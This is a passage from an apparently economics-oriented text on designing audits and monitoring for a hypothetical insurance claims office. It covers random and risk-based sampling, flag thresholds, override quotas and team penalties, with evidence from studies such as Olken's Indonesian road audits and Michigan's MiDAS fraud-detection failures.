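A fixed budget secures the number of audits but not their quality. If hurried auditors caught only a quarter of skipped checks, the office would need 870 audits to deter skipping, but the budget covers only 450. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that effort in auditing may be impossible to observe. He adds that a random audit plan is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell whether the principal followed it. The office could address the second problem by drawing the file numbers in a public lottery after the month ends and publishing how many of those files it audited.

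An independent audit unit can also help, depending on how the office rewards it. If the unit has to examine every file drawn for audit, it will keep auditing even when reviewers do their checks. If it instead earns 1,200 euros for each skipped check it exposes, it will have the same problem as the manager and stop auditing once skipping falls below 10%. A bounty of 6,000 euros would lower that threshold to 2%, but would also give the unit a strong reason to call doubtful cases violations.

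Pollrich has a different solution for cases where the agent reports private information. Suppose a vendor reviews denials for the office and knows whether its costs are high or low. The office pays more if they are high. If low-cost vendors always report their costs truthfully, then any vendor that claims high costs is telling the truth, and auditing the claim wastes money. But without audits, low-cost vendors will claim high costs too.

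In Pollrich's scheme, the vendor reports its costs to a mediator, who then chooses a contract partly at random. The office sees the contract but not the report, so it stays uncertain enough about the vendor's costs for an audit to be worth the money. This uncertainty leaves the office better off, provided the mediator keeps the report secret. The scheme assumes that an audit reveals the true costs. It does not directly solve the problem of skipped checks, where the office needs to learn what a reviewer did rather than what a vendor knows.

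### Fines and bonuses in the laboratory

An office could also pay reviewers a bonus when an audit confirms good work. In the inspection game, this leads reviewers to skip more checks, because the bonus makes each audit more expensive. If the claims office paid 10 euros for every clean audit, the manager would audit only when reviewers skipped at least 11.5% of their checks, so skipping would rise from 10% to 11.5%.

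In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested fines and bonuses with people playing an inspection game. Standard theory predicted that fines would reduce violations and bonuses would increase them. Fines worked as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than expected. This suggests that managers can reward good work with less risk of increasing violations than the theory implies, though it does not show that bonuses prevent shirking.

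Reviewers and managers also deal with each other month after month, which gives them reasons to cooperate that a single round does not. *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports another experiment, in which employers and employees played repeatedly and employers could choose to punish or reward after seeing how a round had gone. When employers could do so only after an inspection, punishments and rewards reduced shirking about equally well. When they could do so without inspecting, rewards worked better. The 10% figure for the claims office may therefore be too pessimistic for a workplace where people expect to keep working together. But players in a laboratory risk small sums, and an employer there deals with one employee rather than 10,000 files.

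### Varying the audit rate in a call centre

The deterrence condition assumes that all reviewers are "rational cheaters", the term Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) use in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* for people who shirk whenever it pays. The researchers tested this idea at a telephone fundraising company, where employees earned more when they reported more pledges and so could gain by inventing some. The company checked by calling back some of the supposed donors. The researchers varied how much monitoring employees experienced and observed how much they cheated.

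Many of the employees cheated more when monitoring was weaker, as the model predicts, but many others did not respond to the changes. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them. Because this field experiment studied people doing their ordinary jobs, it is better evidence about the claims office than a laboratory game would be.

An office that can commit to an audit rate clearly benefits from employees who work honestly without audits. In an office that can't, the inspection game implies that their honesty may let other employees skip more checks. Suppose half of the 20 reviewers always check, and the manager does not know which half. Audits are still worth their cost only when at least 10% of all checks go undone, so the other ten reviewers can skip 20% of theirs, and the total stays the same. If 19 reviewers always checked, the one willing to shirk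 could skip everything. The manager would stop auditing, because only 5% of the office's checks would go undone, too few for random audits to be worth their cost.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

The best evidence on a large change in the audit rate comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a field experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. A project ordinarily had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly selected group of villages that their projects would certainly be audited.

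Olken measured corruption by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with the road's estimated cost. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers about wages. Some material is always lost, even in honest construction, so the team built four short test roads to measure the normal losses.

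Olken could not account for 27.7% of road spending in villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in villages with them. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but it was significant when Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls. According to the abstract of the working-paper version, the reduction was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

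Olken took care to make the threat of an audit believable. The audit agency sent each village a letter, and auditors visited one village in each subdistrict during construction. Missing spending did not differ significantly between the villages they had visited and those still waiting, which suggests that the effect came from the threat rather than from anything the auditors did on site. The agency carried out the promised final audits only after the engineers had finished measuring, when an audit could no longer change how a village built its road.

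Almost a fifth of the spending was still missing when an audit was certain, and the deterrence condition offers an explanation. With *p* at 1, an official will still steal if (*d* − *f*)*F* is smaller than the gain, and here both the evidence and the penalties were weak. Auditors found some problem in 90% of the villages, but most concerned procedure. Half of the villages had not kept their daily expense ledger properly, and 17% lacked some receipts. An official who had stolen cement and one who had lost the paperwork for it could get much the same report. The audits were still informative, since villages with better administrative scores had less money missing, but procedural findings would seldom support a prosecution.

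Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main sanctions were social, because auditors presented their findings at an open village meeting, and political, because a village head might lose the next election. Olken found that the audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and his estimates imply that missing spending there fell to about 6%. Elections were not randomly assigned, so these villages may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that audits deter more when the penalty is larger.

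Auditing also moved some of the misconduct elsewhere. Auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who got the jobs, and project officials' relatives got more of the work in audited villages. Olken notes that this could be innocent, since an official who wanted a better road might hire relatives because they were more reliable. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a similar problem in a smaller field experiment, in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring made the students' work more accurate only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made them less punctual whatever the penalties. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring did not change that.

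Audits may also discourage other people from keeping watch. Olken had separately invited hundreds of villagers in some places to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and found little effect on missing spending overall. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that the invitations reduced missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points in villages without the extra audits, but had almost no effect in villages with them.

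Part of the difference lay in how the invitations reached people. Local leaders could pass them to their own supporters, while schools sent them home with pupils. The share of spending that was missing was 30.3% in villages with neither invitations nor extra audits, 21.2% with school-delivered invitations alone, 19.2% with audits alone and 20.1% with both. These groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Villagers who knew that auditors were coming attended fewer meetings and raised fewer problems, perhaps because they thought their own efforts would make little difference. If reviewers in the claims office similarly relied on the auditors to notice a colleague's unread files, the office would get less from its 417 audits than the deterrence condition implies.

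## Choosing which decisions to audit

So far the claims office has audited every kind of file at the same rate. An organisation can often do better, because people have a reason to make some false reports but not others. Few taxpayers overstate their income, and few policyholders hide a loss that their insurance covers. An auditor who knows which reports benefit the people making them can skip the rest.

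### Verifying only requests for leniency

Economists call this problem costly state verification. One party knows a fact (the "state"), and the other can learn it only by paying for an inspection. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which reports are worth inspecting. Suppose an insurer cannot see how much a policyholder has lost. If it paid different amounts on claims it did not inspect, policyholders would always make whichever of those claims paid most. The insurer therefore has to pay the same amount on every uninspected claim, and it can pay more only after an inspection.

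In Townsend's model, the insurer should inspect only large losses. A policyholder with a small loss files no claim and receives nothing, as under an ordinary policy with a deductible. Bonds work similarly. A company pays its lenders a fixed sum however much it earned, and nobody goes through its accounts unless it declares that it can't pay.

Townsend first assumed that the inspector checks a given report either always or never, and then showed that checking it at random can be better. If lenders inspect every company that reports failure, a profitable company that pretends to be failing is certain to lose everything, which is much worse than paying the debt. Lenders can therefore inspect less often, as long as a company still expects to do worse by lying than by paying. Companies then still report truthfully, and lenders spend less on inspections. Townsend accepted that this finding weakened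 the paper's results about non-random inspection, and noted that government agencies already varied the timing of bank audits.

### How much randomness saves

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a principal, such as a tax authority, who wants to collect money from people but doesn't know how much they have. They proved that in an efficient scheme the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and that the principal never audits the highest report.

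In their example, half of all taxpayers have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3. An audit costs 1 and always reveals the truth, and a taxpayer caught lying loses everything. The authority raises the most money, after paying for audits, with these rules:

| Reported wealth | Tax due | Chance of an audit | Tax after an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
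| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0% | |

Someone with a wealth of 2 who claims to have 1 has a 40% chance of avoiding an audit and keeping 1, so lying is worth 0.40 on average. Telling the truth is worth the same, because it brings a 20% chance of a full refund of 2. The scheme raises 1.10 per taxpayer after audit costs, compared with at most 1.00 if the authority had to audit each kind of report always or never.

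The refund lets the authority audit less, because only honest taxpayers can collect it. However, the authority has to keep its promise to give the money back after paying for an audit that found nothing wrong. Border and Sobel show that if taxpayers expect the authority to take everything after any audit, it can do no better than audit each kind of report always or never. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government unable to bind itself fully can achieve the same result as one that can, by handing audit policy to a manager and rewarding the manager on publicly observable totals.

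An authority that audits the lowest income reports most often need not single out the poor. Border and Sobel point out that it can first group people by what it can observe, such as occupation or address, and then look for low reports within each group. A surgeon who reports a cleaner's income is a better candidate for an audit than a cleaner who reports the same income.

### Staff who classify cases

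The same reasoning applies whenever staff classify their own work. Suppose the claims office lets reviewers mark a file as complex, and a complex file counts as two towards the monthly target. About 1,000 of the 10,000 files really are complex. Marking a simple file as complex saves a reviewer effort worth 4 euros. An audit of the label costs the usual 60 euros and detects a false label half the time.

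The office needs to audit only 4% of the "complex" labels, because the expected penalty for a false one is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 200 = 4 euros. This takes 40 audits a month and costs 2,400 euros. The 9,000 "simple" labels need no audits, since no reviewer gains by calling a complex file simple. That would change if the office also paid a bonus for speed and gave simple files less scrutiny, because a reviewer might then label a complex file simple and rush through it.

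These audits check only whether the label is correct, not whether the reviewer read the file, so the office still needs its other audits. The same principle applies to vendors who bill more for difficult cases and to managers who grant exceptions to a rule. In each case, the office should ask which classification benefits the person choosing it and concentrate its audits on the cases given that classification.

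### A separate audit rate for each report

Das and colleagues extend this approach to any number of categories. The principal announces an audit rate for each possible report, and people then decide what to report. Someone who falsely reports category *k* can expect

$$\text{pay}(k) - p_k \times \text{penalty}(k)$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of an audit for that report. Everyone who lies chooses whichever report makes this amount largest. People whose honest pay is higher than that amount tell the truth, and people whose honest pay is lower all lie in the same way.

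In their two-category example, half the people belong in the low category and half in the high one. The principal pays 1 for a low report and 2 for a high one. The penalty is 3 for a false low report and 4 for a false high one, and an audit costs 1. An accurate low report is worth 3 to the principal, an accurate high report is worth 4, and a false report is worth nothing. Auditing low reports is pointless, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

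A person in the low category earns 1 by telling the truth and $2 - 4p$ by lying, where $p$ is the share of high reports the principal audits. If the principal audits just over a quarter of them, everyone tells the truth and the principal gains about 1.875 per person. At exactly a quarter, people in the low category earn the same either way, and if they all lie, the principal's gain falls to 0.25.

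This example therefore has no best audit rate. Any rate above a quarter could be lowered slightly to save money, but a rate of exactly a quarter risks the worst outcome. In practice, adding a small safety margin by auditing 26% of high reports instead of 25% lowers the principal's gain by only 0.005 per person.

Das and colleagues also find that preventing every false report is not always worth the cost of the audits. In one of their simulations, when most people belong in the highest category, the principal does better to let everyone claim it than to pay for enough audits to stop the few who shouldn't. A principal concerned with everyone's welfare tolerates more false reports than one concerned only with its own, because an undeserved payment is a loss to the principal but a gain to the person who receives it.

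### When a fixed number of audits is too few

A fixed audit budget can fail even if it exceeds what honest reporting requires. In the two-category example with 1,000 people, 500 honest high reports need about 125 audits, a rate of 25%. If the budget covers 200 audits but everyone reports high, the rate is only 20%, and people gain by lying. Honesty and universal lying are therefore both stable under this budget, and the principal needs more than 250 audits to rule out universal lying. Das and colleagues prove more generally that, below a certain budget, there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims the highest category, however the principal allocates its audits.

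The office's 40 audits of complex labels have the same weakness. If reviewers marked all 10,000 files as complex, those audits would cover 0.4% of them, and a false label would carry an expected penalty of 40 cents. To prevent this, the office should promise to audit 4% of complex labels however many there are, and hold enough money in reserve for 400 audits. As long as reviewers believe the promise, the office will rarely have to spend the reserve.

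The principal could also wait for the reports before setting the audit rate. It could announce that it will audit a quarter of high reports if half the people report high, and every report if the proportion is anything else. Das and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, such a rule brings no gain over the best fixed rates. In the example, the rule can secure honesty with an audit rate of exactly a quarter, but a fixed rate slightly above a quarter does almost as well, and the principal can make the difference as small as it likes.

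The result from Das and colleagues requires penalties to grow proportionally no faster than pay from one category to the next. It also requires a principal who knows how many people belong in each category, and enough people that no one person's report changes the overall pattern. The claims office has only 20 reviewers, so one of them could noticeably change the share of complex labels. The result also assumes that audits never make mistakes. Das and colleagues leave small groups and unreliable audits as open problems, so the office should not treat the finding as a reason to ignore a sudden rise in complex labels.

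When the mix of people is unknown and keeps changing, Das and colleagues provide a method for learning audit rates from month to month. It tries different sets of rates and more often uses those that have worked well. Over many rounds, its average result approaches that of the best fixed rates chosen with hindsight.

### Random and risk-based samples

Most organisations also have clues about which files are suspicious. In the earlier illustration, 60% of the files that reviewers skipped were closed within a minute, compared with 3% of those they checked. If reviewers skip 5% of all checks, they skipped about half of the quickly closed files. Auditing one of those is worth roughly 310 euros to the office on average, compared with 30 euros for a file drawn at random. An audit costs 60 euros, so a manager who looks only at this month's results will want to audit only quickly closed files.

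If the office did that, reviewers could safely skip every check by leaving each file open for 61 seconds. The office must keep some random audits so that no kind of file is safe to neglect. Where the effort saved is worth 4 euros, the chance of an audit has to stay at about 4.2%, even for files that don't look suspicious.

Targeting can reduce the number of audits if it concentrates on the files that reviewers are most tempted to skip. Suppose half of the files take 2 euros of effort to check and the other half take 6, and the office can tell them apart by their length. A single audit rate would have to be 6.25% to keep reviewers checking the long files, which means 625 audits a month. With separate rates of 2.08% and 6.25%, the office needs only 417 audits and saves 12,500 euros a month. The selection is still random within each group, so reviewers can't tell which long files the office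 will audit.

Brzustowski and Erlanson's *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (2024) studies how a principal should divide money among people who all want more of it when the principal can audit only some of them. The best scheme randomly audits reports above a cutoff and changes how much people receive so that fewer of them are tempted to exaggerate.

Unpredictability matters as much as the number of audits. If the office audited every 24th file in the queue, a reviewer who noticed could check about 21 files a month and skip the other 479. Reviewers could also skip files if auditors came only in the first week of the month, or if staff learned which clues the office used to select files. Choosing files by lottery after the month ends, as suggested earlier, would keep reviewers from knowing which ones are safe to skip.

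Random audits are also the only simple way to find out how common violations are, because neither suspicious files nor appealed denials are typical of the rest. Di Porto and co-authors estimated tax evasion in Italy from non-random audits alone, but they needed a full model of how taxpayers and auditors respond to each other, and their estimate depends on that model being accurate. Random sampling needs no such assumptions, and it should continue even after good results because reviewers, software and claims change.

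### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the office audits 417 randomly chosen files and finds no skipped checks. There may still be some. If a share *q* of all files had skipped checks that an audit would detect, the chance of finding none would be $(1-q)^{417}$. This chance drops to 5% when *q* is about 0.7%, so the office can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.7% of files have detectable skipped checks. Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

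The office's audits miss half of all skipped checks, so the limit on actual failures is twice as high, at about 1.4%. As many as 140 of the month's 10,000 checks could have been skipped. The percentage depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of files. If the software denied 100,000 claims a month, the same 417 clean audits would give the same 1.4%, but up to about 1,400 checks could have been skipped.

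A result of no flags should worry the office. Its audits wrongly flag 2% of properly checked files, so 417 audits should produce about eight flags even if reviewers checked every file properly. The chance of getting none is about one in 4,600. A more likely explanation is that the auditors are not looking carefully or are dropping awkward cases. The calculation above therefore makes sense only if someone rechecks each flag and removes the false ones.

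Without that second look, the office can correct for false flags by calculating

$$\text{share of checks skipped} = \frac{\text{share of audits flagged} - f}{d - f}$$

If 20 of the 417 audits produced flags, the estimate would be 5.8%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The correction requires *d* and *f*, which the office can measure by giving auditors files where it already knows whether the reviewer did the work.

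A random sample can also miss a serious problem in a small category. Suppose the office handles 50 claims a month from people in intensive care, and reviewers skip the check on every one. The 417 audits would include only about two of these claims, and there would be a 35% chance that none of the 50 produced a flag. If mistakes in a small category would do great harm, the office should sample it separately.

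### More flags without less harm

Sampling may still be needed even though AI makes it cheap to screen every file for signs of a violation. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows why, using a model in which a regulator chooses how much to invest in detection and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects the harmful conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again.

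Better monitoring reduces harm only if the regulator invests enough to make it unprofitable for the firm to redesign its methods to evade detection. Below that threshold, the regulator may catch the firm more often, but the firm keeps changing its methods, so the regulator has more work and the public is no safer. The threshold rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. Reviewers who keep finding new ways to get around the file log do something similar on a smaller scale.

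Jin and colleagues add that when there are too few people to review everything the AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose reviewers in the claims office skip 500 of 10,000 checks, software screens every file, and people have time to audit 417 of the flagged files, chosen at random.

| Skipped checks the software flags | Properly checked files the software flags | Total flags | Skipped checks among the 417 files that people audit |
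|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 875 | 191 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,400 | 134 |
| 80% | 1% | 495 | 337 |

In the second row, the software finds more of the skipped checks and produces 60% more flags than in the first, but the auditors reach fewer real violations because false flags take up more of their time. Cutting false positives to 1% helps far more than raising detection to 90%, so an office buying such software should ask about its false-positive rate before its detection rate.

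Some flags will be wrong even in a good system. If reviewers skip 5% of their checks and the office audits 1,000 random files, it can expect 25 correct flags and 19 false ones. If reviewers skip only 1%, it can expect 5 correct flags and about 20 false ones. Because the share of false flags rises as reviewers behave better, the office should investigate each flag before concluding that a reviewer skipped a check.

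### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. A document in the federal case *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* describes a process in which the computer could flag a person, send a questionnaire, decide the case, issue a notice of fraud and begin collecting money. Humans could carry out some of these steps, but they did not have to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's decision rules required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer the questionnaire. The agency therefore treated a missing answer as proof of intent, even if the person had never seen the questions.

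The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer alone had made and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved an investigator. In all, it overturned 43,928 findings, or about 70%, according to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association.

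Many accounts give the error rate as 93%, a figure from an earlier, partial review in which the agency found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) applied it only to cases that the computer had handled alone. The final figures of 85% for those cases and 70% overall are better estimates, and still high. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. This is close to the number of overturned findings, but some people had more than one finding overturned.

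The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer could detect a mismatch in the records, but the legal definition of fraud also required intent, which could not be established from the records.

Other flags came from a poor measure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over three months. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and February and lost the job in March would appear to have worked throughout March while claiming benefits. In another 15%, the agency reversed its decision after getting new information from the claimant, whom it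 could have contacted before making the accusation.

Investigators' decisions were reversed less often than the computer's, but this doesn't show how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. Still, 44% of their decisions were reversed, which suggests that many relied on the same faulty wage figures or decision rules as the computer's.

State law required people found to have committed fraud to repay their benefits plus a 400% penalty, and Carr describes garnished wages, foreclosures and bankruptcies. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later set out to refund $20.8 million. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement in a separate class action, and a court approved it in January 2024. The settlement covered only about 3,000 people, partly because the state's supreme court had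 excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before March 9, 2015.

Returning decisions to people can cause long delays when too many cases are flagged. The agency received a flood of suspicious claims during the pandemic, and in December 2022 it had about 800,000 fraud investigations open, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, citing the state's auditor general. It had made no payments on nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but anyone with a genuine claim also had to wait.

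Appeals would not have revealed the scale of the errors, because only about 7% of the fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 went through an appeal, even though most of the others were wrong. A small random audit would have revealed it. If an investigator had re-examined 20 of the computer's decisions in the first month, about 17 would probably have been wrong.

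## Judging people on a long run of decisions

Each reviewer in the claims office handles 500 files a month, so the office can judge reviewers on a long record instead of one file at a time. At an audit rate of 4.17%, auditors look at about 21 of those files. A reviewer who does every check has a 34% chance of at least one false flag in a month. A reviewer who skips a tenth of the checks has a 76% chance of at least one flag.

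Suppose two of the 20 reviewers skip a tenth of their checks and the other 18 do them all. In an average month, about six of the careful reviewers and one or both of the others will get a flag. So roughly four out of five flagged reviewers have done nothing wrong.

A month with exactly one flag is only 1.25 times as likely for a reviewer who skips a tenth of the checks as for one who skips none, even though audits flag skipped checks 25 times as often as completed ones. The 25-fold ratio applies to a single file. A reviewer who skips a tenth of the checks still completes the rest, so audits flag 6.8% of that reviewer's files, compared with 2% for a careful colleague. The month's 20 or so clean audits reduce the ratio further, because a careful reviewer is more likely to have them.

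### Counting flags over several months

Flags become much more informative as they add up. Over a year, a careful reviewer can expect 5 flags and one who skips a tenth of the checks can expect 17. The table compares five rules that each restart the count after every period.

| The office acts when a reviewer gets | Chance within a year that it acts against a reviewer who does every check | Chance within a year that it acts against one who skips a tenth |
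|---|---|---|
| 1 flag in a month | 99% | over 99% |
| 2 flags in a month | 56% | over 99% |
| 4 flags in three months | 14% | 98% |
| 6 flags in six months | 8% | 98% |
| 10 flags in a year | 3% | 97% |

All five rules catch nearly everyone who skips a tenth of the checks. The longer rules wrongly flag far fewer careful reviewers, but they take longer to catch those who skip. A reviewer who skips a tenth of the checks for a year skips 600 checks, and under the earlier assumptions about the software's mistakes, this causes about 24 people to wrongly lose their payments.

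A separate alarm for extreme cases reduces this problem. If the office also acts on four flags in a single month, a reviewer who skips every check will be caught in the first month 99% of the time. With 20 careful reviewers, the alarm would go off by mistake about once every four or five years.

Any such threshold depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If audits wrongly flagged 4% of properly checked files instead of 2%, a careful reviewer would have a 54% chance of reaching ten flags in a year. A reviewer with unusually messy files might face the higher rate while colleagues face the lower one, so the office should measure the rate separately for each kind of file.

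### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Even a good threshold will sometimes lead to punishment in an office where everyone behaves. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why a group may have to accept this. They study a cartel whose members have agreed to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if someone overproduces or if demand is weak.

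The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a return to competition more likely, and with the right trigger price that risk outweighs the gain.

In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war results from weak demand, and the firms know it. They fight anyway, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would overproduce. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then spends a fifth of its time in price wars although every member keeps to the agreement. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

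The same reasoning applies to more useful kinds of cooperation than cartels. Suppose the claims office lets reviewers work from home as long as total flags stay low, and calls everyone in for ten weeks after a bad month. The manager may be quite sure that a particular bad month was bad luck, but if the manager always waives the rule for that reason, it will have no effect.

The claims office can waste less than Green and Porter's cartel because it knows whose files its auditors flagged, while the cartel's firms cannot tell which of them to suspect. The office can also compensate its reviewers for false penalties, whereas a price war destroys profits.

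People may also find it harder to start cooperating again than the theory assumes. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory study, found some support for Green and Porter's theory, but the data fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones. An office that withdraws a privilege should therefore say in advance when reviewers will get it back.

### Why fewer reviews can work better

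Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, consider three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster reporting of the evidence. The three have the same effect if everyone can see what everyone else does. Their effects differ when monitoring is imperfect, and people may then behave better if evidence accumulates for longer before anyone acts on it.

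For example, if the claims office charges reviewers 200 euros for every flag, a careful reviewer loses an average of 1,000 euros a year to false flags. If it instead imposes one large penalty on anyone who gets ten flags in a year, a single skipped check raises the chance of reaching ten by only about 0.07 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about 5,500 euros to outweigh the 4 euros of effort saved. But a careful reviewer has only a 3.2% chance of paying that penalty, and so loses an average of about 175 euros a year.

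The yearly rule therefore deters the first skipped check at less than a fifth of the cost to careful reviewers. However, it needs a penalty far above the usual ceiling, since ten flags at 200 euros each come to only 2,000 euros. The rule is feasible only if it is legal and fair to impose a heavier sanction for a long record than for a single flag, such as the loss of an annual bonus.

The rule also fails to deter a reviewer who is certain to reach ten flags, because further flags bring no extra penalty. Skipping every check for a year would save this reviewer effort worth 24,000 euros. The monthly alarm solves this problem if the office moves the reviewer to other work as soon as it goes off.

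Reviewers who know their running totals can also exploit the rule. Someone with no flags by the end of November could skip half of December's checks, saving 1,000 euros' worth of effort, with only a 5% chance of reaching ten flags. The monthly alarm would probably detect this, but a reviewer could avoid setting it off by skipping fewer checks. Keeping the totals secret until the end of the year prevents this, but makes it harder for reviewers to contest a false flag while they still remember the file. The office could let reviewers contest flags promptly and keep only the final verdicts secret.

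### Quotas on overrides

A long run of decisions also helps when the office wants to use what reviewers know. A generous reviewer may override too many denials, and one who dislikes the paperwork may override too few. The office cannot tell which overrides are justified without reading the files, but it may know roughly how many justified overrides to expect.

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) shows how to use this knowledge. In one example, two people must choose between two options, and each may care a little or a lot about the outcome. If strong feelings count for more, both will always claim to have them. Now suppose they face 100 such choices, and each person is equally likely to feel strongly or mildly about any of them. The rules can require each person to claim strong feelings exactly 50 times. Exaggerating on one choice then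 means giving up a strong claim on another, so each person does best by using the strong claims where they are true.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove that, for a wide range of collective decisions, the share this method gets wrong shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows, and nobody has to pay anyone. The rule must aim for an efficient result, meaning that no other rule would on average benefit someone without hurting anyone else. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected the limit on how many lies the budget might force people to tell. The corrected limit is looser, but the share of lies still shrinks towards zero.

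In the claims office, the software wrongly denies 5% of claims, or about 25 of a reviewer's 500 files. Suppose every reviewer must override exactly 25 denials a month, and that anyone who reads a file can tell whether the denial was wrong. Say a generous reviewer gets satisfaction worth 10 euros from reversing a wrongful denial and 3 euros from reversing a correct one. This reviewer would override all 500 if there were no quota, but under the quota chooses the wrongful denials, because overriding a correct denial instead of a wrongful one loses 7 euros of satisfaction.

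The quota also works for a reviewer who dislikes overriding and would pay 3 euros to avoid reversing a wrongful denial and 10 euros to avoid reversing a correct one. This reviewer would override nothing if free to choose, but when required to override 25 files, again picks the wrongful denials because they are less unpleasant to reverse. An upper limit alone would have restrained the generous reviewer but would not have made this one override any files.

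The number of wrongful denials among the files varies, though, and may be 20 one month and 31 the next. A strict monthly quota would force about four wrong decisions per reviewer in an average month, or 47 a year. A yearly quota of 300 would force only about 13 a year, because months with more wrongful denials partly offset months with fewer.

Quotas do much worse when caseloads differ. Suppose two reviewers each check 500 claims a month. The software wrongly denies 10 of the first reviewer's car claims and 40 of the second reviewer's water damage claims. If each must reverse exactly 25 denials, the first has to pay 15 claims that the policy does not cover, and the second has to leave 15 people without money they are owed. The quota equals the average number of wrong denials, but it still causes 30 mistakes a month. To avoid this, the office could assign files at random or set a separate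 quota for each type of claim.

A faulty software update could cause a similar problem by producing dozens of wrongful denials at once. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that decisions are independent and that the usual proportions are known, and a faulty update breaks both assumptions. It would also be hard to justify refusing a valid claim only because the reviewer had no overrides left. A better rule would let reviewers exceed the quota but require an audit of every extra override.

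A quota also does not make reviewers read the files. A reviewer could override 25 denials at random, which would correct only one or two wrongful denials and pay about 24 claims that should have been refused. If careful reviewers recognise only 80% of wrongful denials, the quota should be about 20, because with a quota of 25 they would have to guess at the other five.

Quotas can also limit the influence of whoever supplies the evidence. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a decision-maker who fixes in advance how often to take each action, then uses the evidence to decide in which cases to take it. The paper shows that such a rule remains optimal even if the decision-maker is unsure what the supplier wants or knows. For instance, a vendor that profits from denials could still influence which claims the insurer denies, but not how many.

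### Penalties for a whole team

Sometimes an organisation can see what a team achieves but not what each member contributes. If the members share the proceeds, anyone who works harder makes all of the extra effort but gets only part of the benefit, so they all do too little. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström showed that an outsider can solve this by paying the team in full if it reaches the result that proper work would produce, and much less if it falls short. Each member then has a reason to work, because if one person shirks, everyone loses the full payment.

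This becomes expensive when results are noisy. Suppose the claims office knew only the total number of flags for all 20 reviewers. If everyone did every check, it would expect about eight flags a month, with a 2.4% chance of 15 or more in any given month. If it penalised all 20 reviewers whenever the total reached 15, it would have to charge each of them about 9,300 euros to deter any one reviewer from skipping a single check. Even if nobody skipped a check, the office would then take 186,000 euros from the reviewers roughly once every three and a half years.

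The arrangement is also fragile. If two reviewers skipped all their checks, the total would almost certainly reach 15 whatever the others did, so the other 18 would have little reason to keep checking. Since the claims office can trace each flag to a reviewer, it should not penalise the group for skipped checks. Group penalties make more sense in a small team whose members can see each other's work and whose results depend little on luck.

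### Checking a vendor's bills over time

A vendor's past bills can help reveal overbilling. Suppose a vendor reviews 10,000 denials a month for the office and charges extra for complex files, which make up a tenth of them. The number of complex files would usually vary between 940 and 1,060 by chance alone. If the vendor suddenly bills for 1,150, the office has good reason to check a sample of those files.

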